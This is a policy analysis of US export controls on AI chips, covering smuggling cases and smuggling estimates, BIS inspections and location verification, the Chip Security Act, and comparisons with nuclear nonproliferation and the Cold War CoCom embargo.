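Few companies used the Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel. By the middle of 2017, four countries had submitted 16 proposals, about two-thirds of them from Germany, for goods such as machine tools, carbon fibre and frequency changers (Institute for Science and International Security, *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*). By 2025, the channel's working group had held 99 meetings and had no proposals to review, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2025). The channel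 ended with the deal that year.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the server manufacturer, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, links all three to Super Micro, a Californian company. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker.

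According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers in 2024 and 2025 while falsely claiming it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also accuse the defendants of using false records and decoy equipment to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff and a US government inspector.

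Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion in equipment reached China.

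The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with roots in a Chinese gaming firm, is much thinner. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so are unaccounted for, though they are not necessarily in China. The US *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US agents and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed its chief executive.

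By mid-November 2026 the departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), another Reuters report. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded that it conducts enforcement "strictly by the book".

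The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six separate chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Some of the other known cases are much smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice charged four people in a Florida case in which about 400 of Nvidia's older A100s reached China (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). It also accused three people of trying to send millions of dollars' worth of chips through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). Federal agents have arrested the owner of a California technology company over the alleged smuggling of $300 million worth of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Singapore has brought fraud charges over servers worth $390 million.

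### How many chips have smugglers moved?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers extrapolated from known cases by running a model many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024.

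*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, extended the count to the end of 2025. It measured the total in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. It combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

| Method | Main inputs | Median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
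| Diversion | Twelve alleged cases, adjusted for errors and undetected smuggling | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of sellers in China and how many chips each sells | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | A weighted blend of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The twelve cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from the Super Micro allegations and 111,000 from the missing Megaspeed chips. No court has tried either of these two cases, which make up about nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI discounted both, assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, went to China.

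The result depends largely on the assumed detection rate, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other cases come to about 190,000. Taking off a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves roughly 150,000. If investigators and journalists had uncovered a quarter of all diversion, the true total would be about 600,000. It would be about 190,000 if they had uncovered 80 per cent, and 1.5 million if they had uncovered only 10 per cent. Epoch AI's researchers had no direct evidence for the detection rate, so they based their middle value of about 25 per cent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

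The resale estimate has a similar weakness. It assumes between 20 and 200 significant sellers in 2025, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more during the months when the United States had banned the H20. The two estimates also share some cases, and the resale model borrows from the CNAS one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total AI computing power at the median estimate, about a fifth at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the smuggled total is above 300,000, which seems too confident, because the known cases without Megaspeed come to only about 170,000. But the order of magnitude is probably right. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the CNAS figure for 2024 as a base and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, well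 inside Epoch AI's range. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The two trades compared

The table sets Libya's order beside chip smuggling to China.

| | Khan network's sales to Libya | Chip smuggling to China |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 1 million parts for one plant | About 466,000 chips through 2025 (Epoch AI's median) |
| Unit value | Often low: about $3.4 million for SCOPE's whole order | About $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server |
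| Legal sellers | Many makers of metal parts, motors and machine tools | Two main chip designers, but many server makers and distributors |
| Innocent uses | Many for simple parts, almost none for a finished rotor | Nearly all uses are civilian |
| End users | One secret government programme | Many companies |
| Does one shipment matter? | **Yes:** it can hold up the plant and expose the programme | **Rarely** |
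| Does the destination state help? | It is the customer | It allows open resale |

The price of chips gives far more people a reason to smuggle them. One broker arranged a single order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, about as much as the CIA believed Khan had charged Libya for everything. (When the Americans mentioned $100 million, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million.)

The small number of chip designers should make enforcement easier. Khan could approach dozens of engineering companies that knew nothing about centrifuges, whereas almost every smuggled chip starts with Nvidia, which knows exactly what it makes. When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Megaspeed lost its main direct source of new chips. But most buyers get Nvidia's chips through server makers and distributors, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the scheme began inside the company.

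China does not need to run the chip smuggling itself. Prosecutors describe the Super Micro scheme as a way to increase sales. According to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so traders advertise them online and talk to foreign reporters. This openness is one reason researchers can estimate the size of the trade. The legality also puts most of the sellers beyond the reach of American prosecutors, much as Pakistan's protection did for Khan.

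### Why one cargo mattered to Libya

A centrifuge works only if it has every component, so a country can build no more machines than its scarcest part allows. If Libya had received everything else it ordered but lost the 2,208 casings on the BBC China, 22 per cent of its centrifuges would have been useless without replacements, although the casings were only about 0.2 per cent of the million parts. If the missing part had been one that few workshops could make, such as the rotor, losing a single shipment could have stopped the whole plant.

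Smuggled chips, by contrast, each add computing power whether or not the others arrive. If customs officers seize a server with eight H100s, China loses only that server's computing power, about one part in 80,000 of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers have delivered. Even the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment would come to only about 29,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the same mix of chips as in the rest of the case. That is about 4 per cent of the smuggled total and 1.5 per cent of China's stock.

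Losing a shipment of that size could still delay the company waiting for it by months if it had planned to train a model on those servers. But other Chinese developers would be unaffected, and the company could buy from a different broker or rent chips abroad.

Exposure also did more damage in the nuclear case. Libya had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb, so the discovery of five containers of centrifuge parts proved that it was breaking that promise. No treaty forbids a Chinese company from owning an H100. A seized server can help convict a smuggler, but it doesn't give the US government comparable leverage over the Chinese government.

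Chip controls have one advantage over nuclear controls because no one can copy a chip from a sample. Khan's most dangerous goods were drawings and manuals. Iran received centrifuge designs and a few sample centrifuges in the late 1980s and has since developed at least ten models of its own, so stopping later shipments could not undo the first ones. A smuggled H100 adds only its own computing power, and newer chips make it much less useful within a few years. Smugglers therefore have to keep delivering chips, and governments that missed earlier shipments can still do some good by stopping later ones.

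For the same reason, waiting to break up a smuggling network does more harm with chips than with nuclear equipment. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan, so that they could watch him, and later spent years inside his network before they acted. Each shipment they let through was a small part of a slow project. If the Super Micro allegations are correct, officials who watched that scheme for a few weeks at its height would have let through half a billion dollars' worth of servers.

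### Which nuclear tools could work on chips?

Intelligence sharing is the easiest counter-proliferation tool to reuse for chips. The Megaspeed inspection was already a joint operation with Singapore, and CNAS recommends that US intelligence agencies make export control enforcement a top collection priority. The Proliferation Security Initiative would be harder to adapt, because its members agreed to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. A UN panel on chip smuggling is not feasible, because China could veto it.

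The idea behind the procurement channel is more promising, because a buyer with a legal source has less reason to pay a smuggler's price. Demand on the Chinese grey market seemed to fall after the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, although China then restricted imports of the chip. The US policy of considering H200 sales to China case by case could have a similar effect. Buying elsewhere would be weaker evidence of guilt than it was under the Iranian channel, because a Chinese company that did so would be breaking an American rule, not a commitment made by its own government. The United States would also be supplying much of the computing power that the controls were meant to withhold.

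Targeting brokers should achieve more than seizing shipments. Epoch AI suggests that the recent break-up of several large operations may reduce smuggling, which is plausible if a few big schemes carry most of the chips. But the effect may not last as long as it did with Khan. RUSI found that no network quite like his had appeared in the following two decades. Khan offered designs, experts and contacts that few other people had. A chip broker needs a buyer, a supplier and a company to name on the paperwork, so others can take over the business when one goes to prison.

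## Can licensing and enforcement agencies check where chips go?

Officials can check some AI chips, but not enough to know where most of them are. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks, which are official visits to confirm that an exported item is where, and with whom, it is supposed to be. Those checks covered every kind of controlled good, in 73 countries. Software that estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a message could check far more chips at low cost, but no US law yet requires it, and it cannot show who is using the chip.

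### Staff, money and visits

Most of the latest figures below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 and from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the agency head's testimony to a House committee. The enforcement unit's 2025 budget is the figure its head gave Congress (Peters, 2026). The 2022–23 figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), and the 2023 licensing figures come from Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

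| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million (2025) | $122 million (2026) | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 (2026) | 669 |
| Officers posted abroad | 11 (2022–23) | 25 (2026) | 65 |
| End-use checks a year | About 1,500 (2022–23) | 1,840 (2025) | – |
| Licence applications processed | About 38,000 (2023) | About 30,500 (2025) | – |
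| Average licensing time | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) | – |

The enforcement unit is growing, but it started very small. The Super Micro case alone involves technology worth about 20 times the unit's annual budget. Kessler told Congress that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

Licensing has slowed. BIS points out that 62 days is within the 90-day statutory limit and close to the 2024 average, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Members of the chip industry's trade association reported a longer average wait of 76 days in the first half of 2025, even for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, so the extra time has not gone into visiting buyers before approval.

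BIS doesn't publish the number of controlled chips exported each year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million of its Blackwell processors in about a year. He seems to have counted each package as two processors, which would make three million chips. If a tenth of those went to countries where they needed a licence, BIS would have 300,000 new chips a year to track from one product line.

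A visit covers a site rather than a single chip, so if all 300,000 chips were in data centres of 10,000 each, officers could see every site with 30 visits a year. But smugglers tend to buy through small trading companies and resellers, and officers also have to spend time checking aircraft parts and machine tools.

### How an end-use check works

Suppose a US company ships 100 AI servers to a data centre in Malaysia. A check would go roughly as follows.

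1. An analyst at BIS picks the shipment out of export and licensing records because something about it looks risky.
2. The analyst notifies the Malaysian government, the company or both, and the US embassy helps to arrange a date.
3. An export control officer visits the data centre, looks for the servers and asks how the company is using them.
4. The officer recommends one of three ratings: favourable, unfavourable (there are signs of a violation) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check).
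5. If the rating is unfavourable or unverified, the analyst puts the company on an internal watch list, so that licensing officers look harder at its next application. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined checks related to Russia and Belarus and found problems with how the agency chose targets. Analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old and another at shipments up to five years old. Most of those interviewed did not know or use the agency's guide to choosing targets.

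A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024. The auditors found 99 still open in the agency's computer system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those, and managers learned this only from the audit. In 13 other cases, the visits had taken place but analysts had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list, a problem that hiring more officers would not fix.

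The auditors also complain that BIS checks fewer than 1 per cent of exports. BIS replied to the earlier audit that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. That is fair, but BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check.

### China's consent

American officers cannot enter a foreign company's premises without local permission, and in China they depend on the Ministry of Commerce. The two governments exchanged letters on visit procedures in April 2004, but the ministry could still delay visits.

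In October 2022 BIS began penalizing companies for delayed checks. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a company has 60 days after a request to complete a check. If it misses the deadline, BIS puts it on the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies whose legitimacy the agency could not confirm. If the host government is to blame for the delay, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the much more restrictive Entity List after another 60 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List the day it announced the change, and removed nine it had verified.

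The threat seems to have worked. Two months later Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, described a "change in attitude" at the ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during the 2023 fiscal year, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

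China still controls the visits. The Japanese company TIMEWELL reports that accepting a foreign on-site check without official authorisation is a reportable violation under a Chinese whistleblowing system. A Chinese company can therefore get into trouble with US authorities for refusing a visit and with Chinese authorities for accepting one without authorisation.

The American penalty works only on companies that want to keep buying legally. It could help to police the H200 sales to China that BIS has considered case by case since January 2026. A company that buys smuggled chips has no licence to lose, and the ministry has no reason to help American officials find the chips.

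### What a visit can show

An officer inspecting a large data centre has time to examine only some of its servers, which look almost identical. Suppose there should be 1,250 servers with eight chips each, and the officer checks 30 chosen at random. If the owner has diverted 125 servers, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 will be missing. If the owner has diverted only 12, worth perhaps $3–5 million, the chance falls to 25 per cent. The officer would have to check about 275 servers to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

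These odds hold only if every server on the rack is real. The alleged decoys in the Super Micro case were non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check their guides' credentials and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with its built-in secret key, but this takes longer.

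A successful check can also be out of date by the next day, because the owner can move the servers. Counting the chips does not show who is renting them remotely.

### Training, customs data and company compliance

Since the 1990s the United States has helped other governments build export control systems. The State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme trains licensing officers and customs inspectors, and the Energy Department has taught inspectors to recognise nuclear dual-use goods. There is little public evidence that anyone has used either programme to stop shipments of AI chips. The training would need to change, because AI servers look much like ordinary ones.

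The older nonproliferation work has helped indirectly. Malaysia already had a strategic trade law and a licensing office to build on when it began to require permits for American AI chips in 2025.

Support of this kind has shrunk. The State Department paused most foreign assistance in January 2025, including the account that funds its border-security training. The law firm Miller & Chevalier found that BIS's public engagement on export controls declined between the start of 2025 and mid-2026. BIS's 2027 budget request would pay for 290 more special agents, but the agency's statement doesn't address guidance or outreach to exporters, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. Demand for guidance is growing. BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before.

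The regimes also hold meetings where licensing and enforcement officers compare cases. Chip smuggling would fit naturally on the agenda, but the main transit hubs would not be represented. The United States might not be either, since Warren asked in a July 2026 letter whether BIS still sent anyone. BIS has put more effort into trade agreements, several of which require the other country to align with American controls and cooperate on enforcement.

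Customs data helps agencies mainly with tracking the first leg of a chip's journey. An American exporter electronically files the contents, destination and recipient of a controlled shipment before it leaves, and BIS can see the filing. If a buyer in Malaysia then sends the servers on to China, any record of that second leg is in Malaysian customs data. International customs codes also group AI servers with ordinary computers, so a search by code returns many shipments of ordinary computers.

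Companies know more about their own sales than any customs office does. But Nvidia sells many of its chips through intermediaries, and is not liable for later diversion it had no reason to suspect. Larger penalties may make big companies more careful, but not small resellers abroad. BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials.

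### Methods that could work within a year

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten ways of checking chips that they think governments or companies could introduce in about a year. Six concern location.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Cost, decoy servers |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | AI-generated video |
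| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Needs a chip register and secure storage |
| Measuring response delay | High | Works only on installed, connected chips |

The other four concern users and uses, and none rates higher than medium. Exporters could investigate a buyer's ownership more thoroughly, and auditors could confirm that they had done so. Exporters could also compare a buyer's stated purpose with its normal business, and auditors could examine how much computing power a cloud company had given each customer.

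Under a random return request, BIS would choose a chip's serial number from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would not burden data centres much, because they already replace faulty chips. One operator replaced about 0.45 per cent of its A100s and H100s each year.

A smuggler might still meet the deadline, because a courier could fly a chip from southern China to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. But the smuggler would first have to get the chip back from the buyer, and doing this repeatedly would be expensive. Newer systems mount several processors on one board, so returning a single chip may also be more disruptive than one would expect from the A100 and H100 figures.

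Return requests and delay measurement, two of the three methods rated high, are new to export control, so their ratings are predictions. BIS could not do all the checking even with the budget it has requested, so Avellar and Grunewald propose accrediting private auditors to do much of it, though no accreditation system exists yet.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Delay measurement works because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. A message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay adds about 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance by fibre.

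Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a trusted computer called a landmark server is about 30 kilometres away in Singapore.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows that this chip answered, and not a substitute.
3. The reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of Singapore by fibre.
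4. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or 13 through a vacuum, so the chip cannot be in China.

A fast reply shows that a chip is close, because a smuggler can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, since a congested network or an indirect route also causes delay.

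A chip can fake its location if the verifier allows too much time for a reply. If the landmark in Singapore accepted any reply within 30 milliseconds, to allow for poor connections, a chip in Shenzhen could pass. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a direct private cable could carry the message there and back in 26 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend many landmarks near high-risk countries, along with a register of where each chip should be. They also warn that someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements.

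The method would be harder to use in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark in Hanoi could rule out China only if the reply came back in less than about 1.4 milliseconds. The chip's own processing could take up much of that time.

Delay measurement does not detect diversion in transit, because a chip in a crate can't respond to signals, and a smuggler can hide a chip's location by never connecting it to the landmarks. A missing report could still be useful evidence if the rules required every registered chip to report. The method also doesn't detect remote access, since a chip in Johor responds just as quickly when its user is in Beijing.

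### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters use some form of location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In mid-November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence policy bill, whose final text they expected to publish in December.

The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's (2026) blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, instead of requiring delay measurement. Rehman has no legal training, but her main objection is sound. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can rearrange their servers beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice.

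The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, during technical discussions, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is plausible because researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia confirms it is developing location software, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

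Cost is a weak objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. At $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, even the highest annual estimate for the servers would buy roughly 250 to 420 chips.

Security and trust are harder to settle. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building secret access or remote shut-off switches into chips would help hackers. Supporters can reply that a timing check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. But any new firmware can contain mistakes, and foreign customers have to trust Nvidia and the US government not to add more functions later. In July 2025 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American proposals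 to track chips.

Nvidia has tried to reassure customers by making its software optional. An honest data centre could use it to prove that its chips had not moved, which might help it get its next licence. A smuggler would leave it off, so the software will not find many stolen or diverted chips.

The committee's text would require some mechanism, but the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose it. Even if the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

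## Are chip controls nonproliferation or the denial of technology to a rival?

US chip controls are mostly strategic denial, which means withholding technology from a particular rival to stay ahead of it. Many of their tools come from nonproliferation, and officials often cite weapons to justify them. But the strictest rules apply to Chinese companies regardless of how they intend to use the chips. Since 2025 the Trump administration has also bargained with China over the controls, which suits neither nonproliferation nor denial.

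### Two arguments for refusing to sell

The argument for nonproliferation starts from the item.

1. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are dangerous in any new hands, because each new owner adds to the risk of war, accident and theft.
2. Newcomers need equipment or materials that only a few states supply.
3. If one supplier refuses a buyer, the buyer will try the next.
4. All suppliers, including rivals, should therefore apply the same restrictions to everyone and sell only to buyers who can show that the item will stay in peaceful use.

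The argument for strategic denial starts from the buyer.

1. Some technologies add so much to a country's military and economic strength that a lead in them is worth protecting.
2. One rival is strong enough to use such a technology against the states that lead in it.
3. The rival still depends on those states for something it cannot make.
4. Those states should therefore refuse to sell it to the rival, and can go on selling it to anyone who will not pass it on.

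One way to distinguish nonproliferation from denying technology to a rival is to ask how a restricted state could become an ordinary customer. If a country without nuclear weapons joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and puts all its nuclear activities under safeguards, most suppliers will consider selling it a reactor. China has no such option for Nvidia's best chips. Even if a Chinese company opened its data centre to American inspectors and trained only translation software, BIS would still presume that it should refuse the licence.

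Nonproliferation is less even-handed in practice than in theory. The NPT lets five states, including China, keep nuclear weapons, and those five have an interest in remaining the only ones. But the treaty is meant to stop other states from acquiring the weapons, not to keep one of the five behind another. China also already develops advanced AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that the controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive model with downloadable weights.

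### The reasons US officials have given

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first general chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the new policy in a speech. He said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This is a clear case of strategic denial, because the goal is relative to a competitor and China could not satisfy it with any promise about how it would use the chips.

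BIS justified the October 2022 rules by arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. It had already restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015 because it believed their machines were being used for nuclear explosive activities. The 2022 rules were broader, covering advanced chips for any buyer in China, whether or not BIS suspected that buyer of a link to weapons.

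The chips' legal classification is also evidence against calling the controls nonproliferation. Every entry on the US control list has one or more stated reasons for control. The US controls frequency changers, which can drive uranium centrifuges, for nuclear nonproliferation, but it controls AI chips for "regional stability", a broad category that covers military balance. When BIS eased its policy on Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, it amended the section on regional stability, and the background to the rule in the Federal Register refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

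BIS had been similarly direct in its December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment, which it intended "to impair the capability" of certain destinations to produce advanced chips. Nuclear suppliers also try to keep countries from acquiring enrichment plants, so that aim alone does not show whether the controls are nonproliferation or denial of technology to a rival. But nuclear suppliers are trying to prevent the production of bombs, while a chip factory's output is mostly civilian. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on the rules, describes their purpose as limiting Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier AI "for military and civilian purposes".

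Defenders of the weapons rationale can answer that, under China's policy of military-civil fusion, any advanced chip there could end up serving the armed forces. This is a serious reason to refuse sales, but it is about one country's power and would not persuade a government that doesn't see China as a threat. Wassenaar could not adopt it as policy because its members agreed at the outset not to target any state.

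### Should governments guard chips like fissile material?

The best-known attempt to treat AI chips as a nonproliferation problem is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track every advanced chip and keep it from terrorists and other rogue actors, as governments do with enriched uranium. The comparison has some basis, because chips and fissile material are both physical, countable and made in rare, expensive plants.

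Their proposal has a different target from the US rules, however. They would deal with China mainly through deterrence, with each power knowing that the other could sabotage its bid to dominate AI. Their nonproliferation policy is for actors whom no one can deter, and they think rival powers share an interest in it. Applied consistently, that policy would mean tracking chips in Texas as closely as chips in Malaysia. American law does this for enriched uranium, which domestic users need a licence to hold and must account for. But an American company can buy 10,000 H100s for use at home without an export licence or inspection.

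Nuclear material also has rough thresholds for weapons use that chips lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. No one can give a comparable number of chips, and the number needed for a given task falls as developers find more efficient methods, which is one of Chatham House's main objections to relying on chip controls. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, which is useless for a bomb without further enrichment, so nuclear suppliers can meet a customer's civilian needs while withholding weapons material. Chip suppliers cannot do the same, because no AI chip runs civilian models well and dangerous ones badly.

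### How CoCom denied technology to the Soviet bloc

The closer precedent for the chip rules is CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, says CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of restricted technologies, including computers, telecommunications systems and machine tools.

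If a French company wanted to sell Moscow a computer on CoCom's list, the French government had to ask the committee for an exception. One objection, often from the Americans, was enough to block the sale, so the American veto made CoCom stricter. In Wassenaar, each state decides on its own sales and an objection can block only a change to the common rules, so Russia's veto weakens the regime.

CoCom's members also changed the rules for a country when its place in the rivalry changed. During the Korean War they embargoed China more tightly than the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and in the 1980s the members relaxed their controls on China, which had by then become a useful counterweight to Moscow. A nonproliferation regime would have had trouble justifying the relaxation, because computers were no less useful for weapons research in Beijing than before.

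Whether CoCom worked depends on what it was for. It did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal of the United States, but it may have helped the West stay ahead in advanced technology. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was not a neutral judge, and the CIA reported soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets apply integrated circuits to weapons faster than expected.

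### What CoCom suggests about controls on China

*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons, the first of which is that controls tend to grow. CoCom's members meant to restrict only technology of military value, but a modern army depends on its country's whole economy. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a study for the Pentagon, argued that even commercial computers should be controlled because their spread would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology. American officials then turned their attention from products to manufacturing know-how, which is much harder to divide into civilian and military kinds.

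Sullivan promised to avoid this with a "small yard" and a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. But BIS has since expanded the controls from chips and the machines that make them to include memory and rented computing power. The Entity List grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025, according to Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*, though many of the additions were Russian companies. Some of this growth was a response to evasion, but that doesn't make the wider controls easier to enforce.

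The Soviet Union evaded export controls through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. In the most damaging case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied advanced milling machinery, and in 1987 US analysts found that Soviet submarines had new propellers that made them much harder to hear. The Soviet economy still fell behind because it was bad at spreading and commercialising the technology it acquired. Chinese companies are far better at this, so evasion is likely to help China more, according to the article.

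China's ability to absorb technology probably does make smuggled chips more valuable to it, but it also means that China loses more when chips don't arrive. Denying a computer to a Soviet factory that would have used it badly did the Soviet Union little harm, whereas a company as capable as DeepSeek could lose a good deal if it were denied 10,000 processors.

The third lesson is that export controls can divide allies. CoCom's members quarrelled even though they faced a common military threat and traded little with the Soviet Union. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to help build a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington gave up in November. China buys far more from the allies than the Soviet Union did, and most of them feel less threatened by it. The dispute over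 the MATCH Act, which Congress may use to try to force allies to control chipmaking machines, has already followed much the same course. Such quarrels matter less for finished AI chips, which the United States controls largely alone.

### When rivals restrict a technology together

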